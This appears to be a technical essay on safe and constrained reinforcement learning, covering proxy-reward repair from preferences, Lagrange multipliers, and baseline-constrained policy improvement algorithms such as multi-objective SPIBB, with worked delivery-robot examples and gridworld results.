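Many corrections to the proxy can fit the same answers. Suppose the proxy gives 10 to a run that the person dislikes and 6 to one they prefer. The method could raise the 6 or lower the 10. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the 10, because in most known cases of gaming, the proxy rewards something too much. They therefore penalise corrections to the preferred run in such a pair, and to both runs in pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. These penalties weaken as the person gives more answers.

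They tested the method on four simulated tasks in which optimising the proxy leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | Resulting behaviour | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real governments |
| Insulin dosing | Puts financial cost first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
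| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block the slip road so that others can't join | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler's square | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy on all four tasks. The researchers compared their method with learning a reward from preferences alone and with other ways of correcting the proxy, using nine training runs for each. On every task except traffic, their method did significantly better than each alternative at some stage. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative did significantly better than it on any task.

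The researchers simulated the answers from each task's true reward, with some random errors, instead of asking people, because so many expert judgements would have cost too much. Each round used 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. Doubling the noise in the answers made the results worse on the tomato task, the only one where they tried this. The repaired reward can still be a flawed proxy. On the insulin task, training on it for much longer eventually made the policy worse.

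The method also recombines the objectives into a single reward. In the pandemic task, the correction has to capture both the missing political cost and its importance relative to health and the economy. A designer using separate requirements could instead list lockdown severity as its own objective.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward, even though nobody has written that reward down. The proof assumes error-free answers and a comparison of every run that one policy could produce with every run that the other could, and the experiments didn't meet these conditions. The method can also stop improving too early. Every comparison involves the reference policy, so once the new policy beats it and the reward ranks the two correctly, the answers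 lead to little further correction. The researchers construct a small example in which the method settles on a policy that is better than the reference but not the best available.

A common alternative is to leave the proxy unchanged and penalise the new policy for departing from the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this can't work well if both the proxy and the reference policy are poor. A strong penalty limits performance by keeping the new policy close to the poor reference policy, while a weak one lets the new policy exploit the proxy. In their experiments, this approach did worse than repairing the reward, even though they used the true reward to choose the best form and strength of penalty. They also tried combining the penalty with learning from preferences, and replacing the reference policy with the latest trained policy after each round, which made no substantial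 difference.

The non-degradation requirement compares returns rather than actions, so it doesn't impose this cap. A new policy can behave very differently from the baseline as long as none of its returns falls too far below the baseline's. But an algorithm that copies the baseline where there are few records keeps the new policy close to it, so a poor baseline can still limit what the algorithm learns.

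## Setting the limits and pricing the trade-off with the primary objective

After choosing the objectives and the baseline, the designer must set a numerical limit for each requirement. The limit can be absolute, such as "average harm at most 2", or relative, such as "no more harm than the baseline causes". For the delivery robot, these limits are the same because the old robot's average harm is 2. Either kind of limit reduces deliveries by an amount the designer can calculate.

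### Absolute and relative limits

If C(π) is the average harm under policy π, the two kinds of limit are

absolute: C(π) ≤ c

relative: C(π) ≤ C(π_b) + ζ

An absolute limit suits a quantity with an outside standard, such as a legal maximum or a budget. It also lets researchers compare algorithms that have different starting points. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, calls a policy safe if its average cost per run is below 25, whichever algorithm produced it.

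But the designer has to choose c in advance, and even checking whether any policy meets a set of limits can be hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that if policies may randomise and all the rewards share a discount factor, the check is a linear program, which computers can usually solve quickly. If policies may not randomise, the check is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large problem. A relative limit avoids this check because the baseline already meets the limit.

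The difference between absolute and relative limits matters too when the designer has only recorded data. Satija and colleagues note that their method can also enforce an absolute limit, provided the limit is no stricter than the baseline's return plus the estimated improvement, minus a margin for error. If the limit is stricter, the algorithm returns "no solution found", whereas with a relative limit it can always return the baseline.

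A relative limit is convenient, but it allows a policy to keep the baseline's faults. The gridworld that Satija and colleagues used has pits in about 30% of its cells, and the standard version of the task allows the agent at most two steps in them. They instead counted a policy as a failure if it did worse than the baseline. They made the baselines by mixing a good policy with random movement, and the worst baseline was 90% random. A policy could improve on that baseline and still spend far more than two steps in the pits.

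A designer can set both an absolute limit and a limit relative to the baseline on the same objective, and the stricter one then determines which policies are allowed. If that is the absolute limit, the baseline no longer guarantees that an acceptable policy exists.

### What a tighter limit costs

The table shows the most the robot can deliver under different harm limits, leaving aside any minimum for deliveries.

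| Harm limit | Best policy | Delivery value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow | 0 |
| 0.5 | Medium on half of trips, slow on half | 3 |
| 1 | Medium | 6 |
| 2 | Medium on 2/3 of trips, fast on 1/3 | 7.33 |
| 3 | Medium on 1/3 of trips, fast on 2/3 | 8.67 |
| 4 or more | Fast | 10 |

When the harm limit is between 1 and 4, delivery value falls by 4/3 for each unit the limit is tightened. Below 1, it falls by 6 per unit. Above 4, the limit has no effect because even the fast route meets it.

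As the limit gets tighter, the value lost for each additional unit of harm avoided never falls, because the robot starts with the reductions that lose the least value per unit. It first replaces fast trips with medium ones, which loses 4 in value for every 3 units of harm avoided. Once no fast trips are left, it replaces medium trips with slow ones, which loses 6 in value for every unit of harm avoided.

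This smooth trade-off depends on randomising. A robot that must always take the same route delivers 6 under any limit from 1 up to just below 4, so loosening the limit from 1 to 3 gains nothing. Some designers will accept that loss because randomised decisions can be hard to explain or account for. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that rolls a die to decide what each customer sees. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the website's decisions reproducible but wouldn't solve either problem.

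### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

In a realistic task nobody can draw up this table, but the learning algorithm can estimate the price. Instead of enforcing the harm limit of 2 directly, suppose the designer charges the robot μ for each unit of average harm above 2 and pays it μ for each unit below. Its score is then

delivery value − μ × (harm − 2)

| Charge μ | Slow | Medium | Fast | Highest score |
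|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 4/3 | 2.67 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

A policy that meets the limit incurs no charge, so its score is at least its delivery value. The highest score in each row is therefore an upper bound on the best delivery value within the limit. The lowest of these bounds is 7.33, at μ = 4/3, and it equals the best delivery value within the limit. The charge that gives the lowest bound is the Lagrange multiplier, and it matches the price from the first table.

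*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the general problem in this form, as a maximum over policies of the minimum over the multiplier μ ≥ 0. Algorithms usually find μ by raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is within the limit. According to *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the value μ settles at is exactly the trade-off between reward and cost that the designer wanted.

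The designer can use the multiplier to judge whether a requirement sacrifices too much of the primary objective. At a harm limit of 2, the robot's operator has to decide whether avoiding one more unit of harm is worth losing 1.33 in delivery value. If it is, the limit should be tighter, and if it isn't, the limit could be looser. An operator can decide this without settling on an exact weight. If they think harm matters between two and five times as much as delivery value, they should tighten the limit to 1 and stop there, because avoiding the next unit would reduce delivery value by 6. When the multiplier is zero, loosening the limit slightly wouldn't improve the primary objective.

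The multiplier measures the trade-off only for small changes in the limit. At a limit of exactly 1, loosening the limit raises the primary objective by 4/3 per unit, tightening it lowers the objective by 6 per unit, and any multiplier between 4/3 and 6 gives the same lowest bound. An algorithm might report 2 or 5, and the designer could not learn the effect of either change from that number. Training again with a slightly different limit is slower but measures the effect directly. The multiplier also depends on the units, and when there are several requirements, each multiplier holds only if the other limits stay fixed.

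A multiplier taken from a running algorithm may not measure how much the primary objective would improve if a requirement were loosened. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, with no primary objective to maximise. The harder requirements had higher average multipliers. Since loosening them could not have improved a primary objective, the multipliers evidently measured how hard each requirement was to meet.

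### Why a fixed penalty does not find the best policy

Subtracting 4/3 of the harm from the delivery value and training on the result as an ordinary reward does not reliably keep harm within the limit, even though 4/3 is the correct price. With a penalty below 4/3 the learner always takes the fast route, between 4/3 and 6 it always takes the medium route, and above 6 it always takes the slow route. At exactly 4/3, the fast and medium routes both score 4.67, and so does every mixture of them. The reward therefore doesn't favor taking the fast route on a third of trips over taking it every time, which would cause twice the permitted harm.

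A penalty of 2 produces a policy within the limit, the medium route, but gives up 1.33 deliveries. This loss may be acceptable, especially to a designer who doesn't want a randomised policy. But the designer still has to find a penalty in the right range, which is why *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots to follow safety limits, adjusts the penalty during training.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which every fixed weighting either favours the wrong behaviour or favours none. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It achieves this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, which leads it to spend a third of its time in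 each place.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the base and w_1 or w_2 for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. It then spends only half its time in the two regions combined, less than the required two-thirds. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, all policies earn the same reward.

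The general reason is that an ordinary problem with one reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every best policy under the limits also maximises the weighted reward at the optimal multipliers. If all the best policies under the limits randomise, at least one policy that doesn't randomise must match their weighted reward while either breaking a limit or falling short on the primary objective.

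*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, Alice does equally well whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her, so she should randomise too. Similarly, the learner needs the mixture that would still be best if the penalty could change in response. This is why algorithms for these problems keep adjusting the multiplier instead of finding its value and training with it fixed.

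### What a single reward function can express

Weighted sums can't express a limit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no other single reward function can either if it depends only on the current state and action (a Markovian reward).

Here, a task is a rule that ranks all policies using their returns J_1, …, J_k. A single reward function expresses the task if its return ranks every policy in the same order. It must use the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor as the original rewards R_1, …, R_k. The theorem states that if any Markovian reward expresses the task, then some weighted sum w_1 R_1 + … + w_k R_k does too. The weights can be any real numbers.

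One of the tasks they consider is maximising J_2 subject to J_1 ≥ c. A policy that meets the limit always ranks above one that doesn't. Policies that meet it are ranked by J_2, and policies that fail it by J_1. No single Markovian reward can express this task unless at least one of the following is true:

- R_1 and R_2 rank all policies in the same order.
- No policy has a J_1 above c.
- Every policy has a J_1 of at least c.

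None of these holds for the robot with a harm limit of 2, so weights fail. Taking the fast route on a third of trips ranks above always taking the medium route, because it delivers more and still meets the limit, and above always taking the fast route, which breaks the limit. But any weighted sum scores the mixture between the two pure routes, so it can't rank the mixture above both.

The theorem concerns rewards that must rank every policy, which is a demanding requirement. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others always works. Skalse and Abate reply that training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. That is a good reason to care about more than the optimum, though few designers need the exact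 order of all the policies that fail. Skalse and Abate's appendix also shows that no Markovian reward can make a stochastic policy the only optimal one, a result that doesn't depend on the full ranking.

These results also bear on the reward hypothesis. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) likewise finds that a fixed reward for states and actions can't capture a broad class of goals, including problems with limits. It treats these goals as a game between a player that chooses the policy and another that keeps changing the reward. A designer can still use ordinary learning algorithms within this method, but has to state the limits separately.

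### Choosing what to maximise

The limits leave many policies to choose from, so the designer also has to say what the learner should maximise. The learner can maximise one objective, a weighted sum of several, or several in strict order of priority, where a lower objective only breaks ties on the higher ones. The table shows what the robot does under each rule. In the first three rows, it must deliver at least 5 and cause at most 2 units of harm, as the baseline does.

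| What the robot maximises | Delivery value | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, within the requirements | 7.33 | 2 |
| Low harm, within the requirements | 5 | 0.83 |
| Deliveries minus twice the harm, within the requirements | 6 | 1 |
| Strict priority to deliveries, no requirements | 10 | 4 |
| Strict priority to low harm, no requirements | 0 | 0 |

**A single primary objective** is the easiest to explain, but it doesn't reward the learner for beating the baseline on any other objective. In the first two rows, the robot does no better than required on the other objective.

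A weighted sum gives that credit, and the requirements limit the damage if the weights are wrong. The weights also change what the multiplier means. If the primary objective already subtracts 1 for each unit of harm, the multiplier on the harm limit falls from 4/3 to 1/3, because it now measures only the penalty added to that weight. A designer who reads it as the full penalty on harm will underestimate how much the limit reduces the rest of the primary objective.

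The result can stay the same over a wide range of weights and then jump. For example, any harm weight between 4/3 and 6 gives the medium route. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* instead uses smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which measures how far each objective is from the best value that any safe policy achieves and concentrates on the largest weighted shortfall. The paper proves that varying the weights in this formula can reach every safe Pareto optimal policy. With a harm limit of 2, no delivery minimum and no smoothing, equal weights would give the robot a delivery value of about 6.2 and a harm of 1.1. Doubling the weight on harm would lower these to 5.5 and 0.9. This gives the designer finer control, but the weights are no easier to choose because they still depend on the units.

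**A strict priority order** needs no weights or limits, but it accepts any loss on a lower objective for the smallest gain on a higher one. If low harm comes first, the robot gives up all its deliveries to avoid the last unit of harm. The lower objectives rarely affect the choice, because two policies seldom have exactly equal returns on the higher one. Skalse and Abate show that no single Markovian reward can express a strict priority order over all policies if at least two of the rewards are non-trivial (not the same for every policy) and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A large enough weight can still select the same best policy, as any harm weight above 6 does for the robot. Strict priority is more useful for choosing among policies that meet the requirements and tie on the primary objective.

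### What the allowance buys

The allowance ζ loosens every relative limit. If the robot maximises deliveries and ζ is 0.3, the harm limit rises from 2 to 2.3 and the delivery minimum falls from 5 to 4.7. The harm limit has a multiplier of 4/3 and the delivery minimum has a multiplier of zero, so the best delivery value rises by 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.4. For small allowances, the gain is the allowance times the sum of the multipliers.

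A positive allowance also lets the learner change a baseline that no policy dominates. For example, if the old robot always took the medium route, an allowance of 0.3 would let the new one take the fast route on a tenth of trips, for a delivery value of 6.4 and a harm of 1.3. This is an improvement only under some sets of weights. By setting the allowance, the designer has agreed that 0.4 more in deliveries is worth 0.3 more in harm, perhaps without having thought about it.

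A positive allowance also means that the baseline meets every limit with room to spare. Many guarantees for learning under limits assume that such a policy exists, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* assumes in its main results that the learner knows one and its costs. With a zero allowance, the baseline sits exactly on every limit and doesn't qualify. A very small positive allowance is enough, but it leaves little room to explore.

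The allowance also leaves room for errors in estimating returns from limited records. With a zero allowance, the learner has to show that a policy is no worse on any objective, which is difficult when the true difference is close to zero. The allowance is separate from the failure probability δ, which the designer sets when planning the safety test.

Allowances can add up when a system is replaced repeatedly. If each new policy becomes the baseline for the next, ten replacements with an allowance of 0.1 could raise the robot's harm from 2 to almost 3, even though every replacement met its requirement. The designer can prevent this by comparing every new policy with the original baseline, or by adding a fixed absolute limit.

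## Learning an improved policy from recorded data

Once the designer has chosen the objectives, the baseline and the limits, an algorithm has to find a policy that meets them. Often it has only records of what the baseline did, because trying new policies on patients or customers would be too risky. The algorithm has to predict how a different policy would have done, and its predictions are least reliable for actions that the baseline seldom took. A learner that picks the actions with the highest estimates will often pick ones that it has overestimated.

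Multi-objective SPIBB, an algorithm by Satija and colleagues, limits how far the new policy can move from the baseline on actions with few records. It also requires the new policy's estimated result to be at least as good as the baseline's on every objective.

### Staying close to the baseline where records are scarce

SPIBB stands for "safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping", the single-reward method of Laroche and colleagues that copies the baseline's probability for rarely recorded actions. An action counts as rare in a state if the records contain it there fewer times than a threshold N. The algorithm can divide the remaining probability among the other actions as it likes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true return then falls by no more than

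(4 v_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) )

minus the improvement that the algorithm estimates. Here |X| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor and v_max is the largest size that an expected return can have. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but leaves fewer actions that the algorithm can change.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may take a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. It has no guarantee, yet in their experiments it was even safer than the original and usually performed better.

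With this threshold, one missing record can decide whether an action's probability may change freely or not at all. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead multiplies the size of each action's change in probability by the uncertainty about that action, and requires that the sum of these products in any state not exceed a limit ε. This method, Soft-SPIBB, can make a large change to the probability of a well-recorded action or a small change to that of a rarely recorded one.

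An alternative is to leave the policy unrestricted and lower the estimated value of actions with few records. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), on two test problems with 10,000 runs of each algorithm. Lowering the estimates gave better results on average, but restricting the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially when there were few records. The worst runs matter most to a designer who wants to avoid replacing a working system with a worse one.

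### The multi-objective algorithm

Satija and colleagues built on Soft-SPIBB because it had done better than SPIBB in earlier tests. Their algorithm has five steps.

1. **Estimate the model.** For each action in each state, the algorithm works out from the records how often each next state followed and what each reward was on average. In this estimated model, it calculates the baseline's value in every state and the advantage A_k(x,a) of every action a in every state x, for every objective k.

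2. **Bound the error.** If action a appears n times in state x, the error bound is

   e(x,a) = √( (2/n) × ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ).

With probability about 1 − δ, the estimated probabilities of the next states differ from the true ones by at most e(x,a) in total, and each average reward is off by at most e(x,a) times the largest possible reward. Quadrupling the number of records halves e(x,a).

3. **Limit the deviation.** In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

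   Σ_a e(x,a) × |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε.

4. **Require a non-negative average advantage.** In every state and for every objective k,

   Σ_a π(a|x) × A_k(x,a) ≥ 0.

5. **Choose the best policy that remains.** In each state, the algorithm picks the action probabilities that give the highest weighted sum of estimated values. It then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats this step until the policy stops improving.

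Step 5 is a linear program in each state. The absolute values in step 3 aren't linear, but the algorithm can replace each action's absolute value with a variable that must be at least as large as the change in either direction, and apply the limit to those variables. A solution always exists because the baseline satisfies steps 3 and 4.

The method assumes that the designer knows the baseline's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the SPIBB guarantees to the case where the algorithm has to estimate those probabilities from the same records.

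The failure probability δ also has little effect on e(x,a). In a problem with 100 states and four actions, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers every error bound by only about 1.4%, because the term 2^|X| in the formula is much larger. The designer therefore controls the algorithm's caution mainly through ε.

### One state worked through

Suppose a state has three actions and there are two objectives, with all the weight on the first.

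| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Estimated value, objective 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Estimated value, objective 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Error bound | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The error bounds imply that action 1 appears in the records 100 times as often as action 3, and action 2 appears 25 times as often as action 3. The counts would normally be more even under this baseline, but the exaggerated gap makes the effect easier to see.

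The baseline's average value is 5.6 on the first objective and 4.7 on the second. Subtracting these from the action values gives advantages of (−1.6, 0.4, 3.4) and (0.3, 1.3, −2.7). Action 3 looks best on the first objective and worst on the second, and the records contain little data on it.

Let ε be 0.1. Moving a probability p from action 1 to action 2 uses 0.3p of this budget and raises the first objective by 2p, a gain of about 6.7 per unit of budget. Moving it from action 1 to action 3 raises the objective by 5p but uses 1.1p, a gain of about 4.5 per unit. The algorithm therefore uses the whole budget to move a probability of 0.1/0.3, or one third, from action 1 to action 2. The table compares this result with those of simpler rules.

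| Rule | Action probabilities | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Weighted sum only | (0, 0, 1) | 9 | 2 |
| Weighted sum with the advantage rule | (0, 0.675, 0.325) | 6.98 | 4.7 |
| Weighted sum with both rules | (0.17, 0.63, 0.20) | 6.27 | 5.03 |

The advantage rule alone gives a higher estimate on the first objective than both rules together, but it relies on action 3. If action 3 is really worth 0 on the second objective instead of 2, the baseline is worth 4.3 on that objective and the policy in the third row is worth 4.05, which breaks the requirement. The policy in the last row is worth 4.63, still 0.33 more than the baseline, because it takes action 3 exactly as often as the baseline does and the mistake lowers both policies' values by the same amount.

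In this state, the advantage rule did not affect the final answer because the policy reached the budget limit first. If the budget ε is raised to 0.25 or above, the algorithm chooses the policy in the third row, and only the advantage rule stops it from using action 3 even more.

### Why no objective falls in the estimated model

The advantage rule applies to one state at a time, while the non-degradation requirement is about the return from a whole run. The performance difference lemma connects the two. For each objective k,

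J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) = (1/(1 − γ)) × Σ_x ρ(x) × Σ_a π(a|x) A_k(x,a)

where ρ(x) is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state x. (Satija and colleagues leave out the factor 1/(1 − γ) in their version, which doesn't affect the sign.)

The proof considers an agent that follows the new policy for the first t steps and the baseline from then on. Switching one step later changes the agent's return by γ^t times the average advantage of the new policy's action at the added step. The agent follows only the baseline when t = 0, and approaches following only the new policy as t grows. Adding up all the changes therefore gives the difference between the two policies' returns, and grouping them by state gives the formula.

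Every ρ(x) is at least zero, and step 4 makes every inner sum at least zero, so the difference is at least zero for every objective. No objective therefore falls in the estimated model. This part of the argument uses no statistics and holds however few records there are, but it applies only to the estimated model, which may be wrong.

The rule in step 4 is stricter than necessary, because only the total over all states has to be non-negative. Suppose the delivery robot spends half its time on busy streets and half on quiet ones. A new policy that does 0.1 worse on harm in the quiet streets and 1 better in the busy ones would reduce harm overall, but step 4 rules it out. The stricter rule ensures, at least in the model, that the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline from any starting state.

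Checking only the total is harder because the total depends on how often the new policy visits each state, and these frequencies change whenever the policy changes. If the objectives share a discount factor, one large linear program could choose the visit frequencies and the policy together. Satija and colleagues use such a program to find the best policies for their test problems, where they know the true model.

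### How far the real returns could fall

The deviation limit is meant to protect against errors in the model. Suppose that each estimated action value under the baseline is within e(x,a) × v_max of the true one. The error in comparing the new policy with the baseline in a state is then at most the sum in step 3 times v_max, which is no more than ε v_max. By the performance difference lemma, errors of this size in every state add up to at most

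ε v_max / (1 − γ).

Satija and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this is the largest loss on any objective. It replaces the allowance ζ, so the designer can't choose the allowance independently of ε.

The bound is too loose to be useful at the settings tested. The discount factor was 0.99, so with ε = 0.1 the bound is 10 v_max. Returns lie between −v_max and v_max, so no policy can lose more than 2 v_max, and the bound rules out nothing. With ε = 0.01, the smallest of the three values in the main comparison, it still allows a loss of v_max.

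Limiting the loss to 1% of v_max would require an ε of 0.0001. In a problem with 100 states and four actions, that setting would let the algorithm move only about 0.04 percentage points of probability from one action to another, even with 10,000 records of each action in a state. The largest datasets in the tests averaged at most 1,000 records per action in each state.

The low failure rates in the experiments are therefore an empirical finding. Keeping the policy near the baseline evidently works on those problems, but the theorem doesn't show that it will work on others.

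### A correction to the theory

The proof of the loss bound also has a gap. Satija and colleagues take the bound from a theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues, and Scholl and colleagues later found two problems with the theory behind Soft-SPIBB. They published the correction first in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022) and then more fully later that year.

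One problem is the assumption that each estimated action value is close to the true one. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to be from its expected value. An action value from an estimated model isn't such an average, because the algorithm calculates it from many estimated probabilities. Scholl and colleagues say they don't know how to apply the inequality to it. Their corrected theorem instead estimates each value by averaging the discounted rewards that actually followed the action in the records. It also replaces v_max with the largest return a single run can have, which may be higher than any expected return.

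The other problem is more serious for Soft-SPIBB itself, which doesn't impose the advantage rule. Without that rule, its guarantee assumes that the uncertainty about the next state and action is, on average, less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current ones. This assumption fails whenever an action can lead to enough different states. For example, if the records contain an action 100 times and it leads to each of four new states equally often, each of those states has about 25 records, so the uncertainty doubles. With a discount factor above about 0.71, two next states are enough to break the assumption. On randomly generated problems with a discount factor above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held everywhere. They conclude that the published Soft-SPIBB algorithms are not provably safe.

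Multi-objective SPIBB avoids this second problem because it always imposes the advantage rule, so it doesn't need the assumption. It still has the first problem because it calculates the advantages from the estimated model. The correction should also work for several objectives if the algorithm averages the recorded returns separately for each objective and divides δ among the objectives. These returns must be independent, so if a run visits the same state several times, the algorithm should use only one of those visits.

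Scholl and colleagues added the advantage rule to Soft-SPIBB, again with a single reward, and found that the provably safe version did only slightly worse than the original. They then tested how useful its guarantee was on Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The problem has just 25 states and five actions. The baseline policy scored 29.5, the best possible policy 43.1 and a random policy 20.7. They set ε to 0.01, which guarantees a score of at least 21.5, only slightly above that of the random policy.

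| Steps in the records | Guaranteed score | Worst 1% of runs, Hoeffding bound | Worst 1% of runs, variance-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.5 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 21.5 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

The guarantee held in every run, and even the worst runs scored far above the guaranteed score. A million steps is a lot of data for such a small problem, though, and with the Hoeffding bound it improved the score by less than 3 points in the worst runs. The last column uses an error bound that shrinks faster when the recorded returns vary little, which helps considerably with large datasets. Halving ε raised the guaranteed score to 25.5 but reduced the million-step result with the Hoeffding bound from 32.1 to 30.9.

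The original SPIBB would need even more data for a guarantee of 21.5. Scholl and colleagues put the threshold at about 1.8 million records for each action in each state, but the formula gives nearly 2.1 million for their stated failure probability of 5%. When they chose the threshold for performance alone, the best values were 7 and 10.

Tighter bounds can narrow this gap. *More for Less* (2023) replaces the square-root formula in SPIBB's guarantee with one based on the beta distribution, which a computer has to solve by search. In a gridworld, the new version started to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB needed for the same guarantee. This reduction is useful, but small compared with the difference between ten records and two million.

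### Tests in gridworlds

Satija and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 random gridworlds, where they could calculate the true return of every policy. The agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite corner in at most 200 steps. Each move succeeds with a probability that depends on the cell and the direction. If a move fails, the agent stays where it is. One objective gives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The other gives −1 for each action taken in a pit.

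The experiments used 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 recorded runs and twelve combinations of weights and baseline quality, with δ = 0.1. A policy failed if it did worse than the baseline on either objective. The table shows each method's pattern of failures.

| Method | How it protects each objective | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum only | It doesn't | High with any amount of data |
| Weighted sum with the advantage rule | Estimated advantages | High with few records, lower with more |
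| Multi-objective SPIBB | Estimated advantages and a deviation limit | Below 10% with any amount of data |
| Importance sampling | A statistical test of the finished policy | Below 10% with any amount of data |

The second and third rows differ only in the deviation limit, so comparing them shows the limit's effect. With few records, the estimated advantages are often wrong, and a policy can appear to beat the baseline on both objectives when it is worse on one. With more records, the estimates improve and the limit matters less. Raising ε from 0.1 to 1 increased the failure rate. Multi-objective SPIBB also improved more on the baseline as the number of records grew.

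In a second comparison, the researchers chose the best settings for each method before the test. With the same number of records, Multi-objective SPIBB then improved on the baseline more than the importance-sampling method did, while still failing less than 10% of the time. But they chose ε by testing candidate values on one random gridworld, discarding those that broke a requirement and keeping the best of the rest. This works when the remaining problems resemble that gridworld and the true returns are known. A hospital with one set of records has no such practice problem unless it builds a simulator it trusts.

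### Comparison with a method that assumes good coverage

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, had already proposed a way to learn from records under several limits. Their algorithm adjusts a Lagrange multiplier for each limit until the estimated returns satisfy all of them. Their guarantee compares the result with the best possible policy rather than the baseline, which is more ambitious, but it depends on how well the records cover the situations that other policies could reach. It assumes a bound on the ratio of how often any policy visits each state-action pair to how often the baseline does. If the baseline never takes some action that another policy would take, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

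Satija and colleagues ran this algorithm on the same 100 gridworlds and found that it often failed, particularly with small datasets. On those, none of the settings they tried kept failures low, even when the multipliers had settled. They had extended the published code themselves, and they report that the results were sensitive to how fast the multipliers changed, so better tuning might have helped somewhat.

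The comparison supports staying close to the baseline when there are few records, but it provides less evidence about which theory is stronger. Satija and colleagues correctly point out that their guarantee needs no assumption about coverage. However, at ε = 0.1, the setting they used in this comparison, their guarantee doesn't rule out any loss either.

### More objectives

To test more objectives, Satija and colleagues added more types of pit, each with its own reward, and put all the weight on reaching the goal. The finding mentioned earlier, that the algorithm mostly returns the baseline beyond 17 objectives, comes from this smaller experiment, which used 10 random gridworlds instead of 100.

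The advantage rule is a more likely cause of this than the error bound, which the number of objectives barely affects. With four actions, there are three independent ways to change the probabilities in a state, and each objective rules out half of the directions of change. If the objectives favoured independent random directions, the chance that a state still allowed some change would be 69% with 5 objectives, 9% with 10 and 0.2% with 17. Avoiding one type of pit may also avoid another in the same grid, so the objectives aren't independent and the true numbers will differ. But the calculation suggests that more data wouldn't solve the problem. A designer with 20 objectives would do better to shorten the list, allow a small loss in each state, or apply the requirements to the totals instead of to every state.

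### Larger problems

Calculating exact values in a model with |X| states takes time proportional to |X|³, and multi-objective SPIBB must do this for every objective. This is manageable with 100 states, where the algorithm took about five seconds, compared with three for the methods without a deviation limit. With 1,000 states, calculating the exact values would take about a thousand times as long.

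*Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) introduces MCTS-SPIBB, an algorithm that chooses each action by simulating possible futures from the agent's current state, rather than working out the whole policy in advance. It therefore uses no computing time on states the agent never visits. As the number of simulations grows, its policy approaches the one SPIBB would have produced. On three standard test problems, it handled much larger versions than SPIBB could.

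*Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) adds a second algorithm, SDP-SPIBB, which keeps SPIBB's approach but uses a more scalable form of dynamic programming to calculate values step by step. For teams of agents, *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the problem into parts. It reports results on simulated computer-network and drone-delivery problems that were too large for earlier methods.

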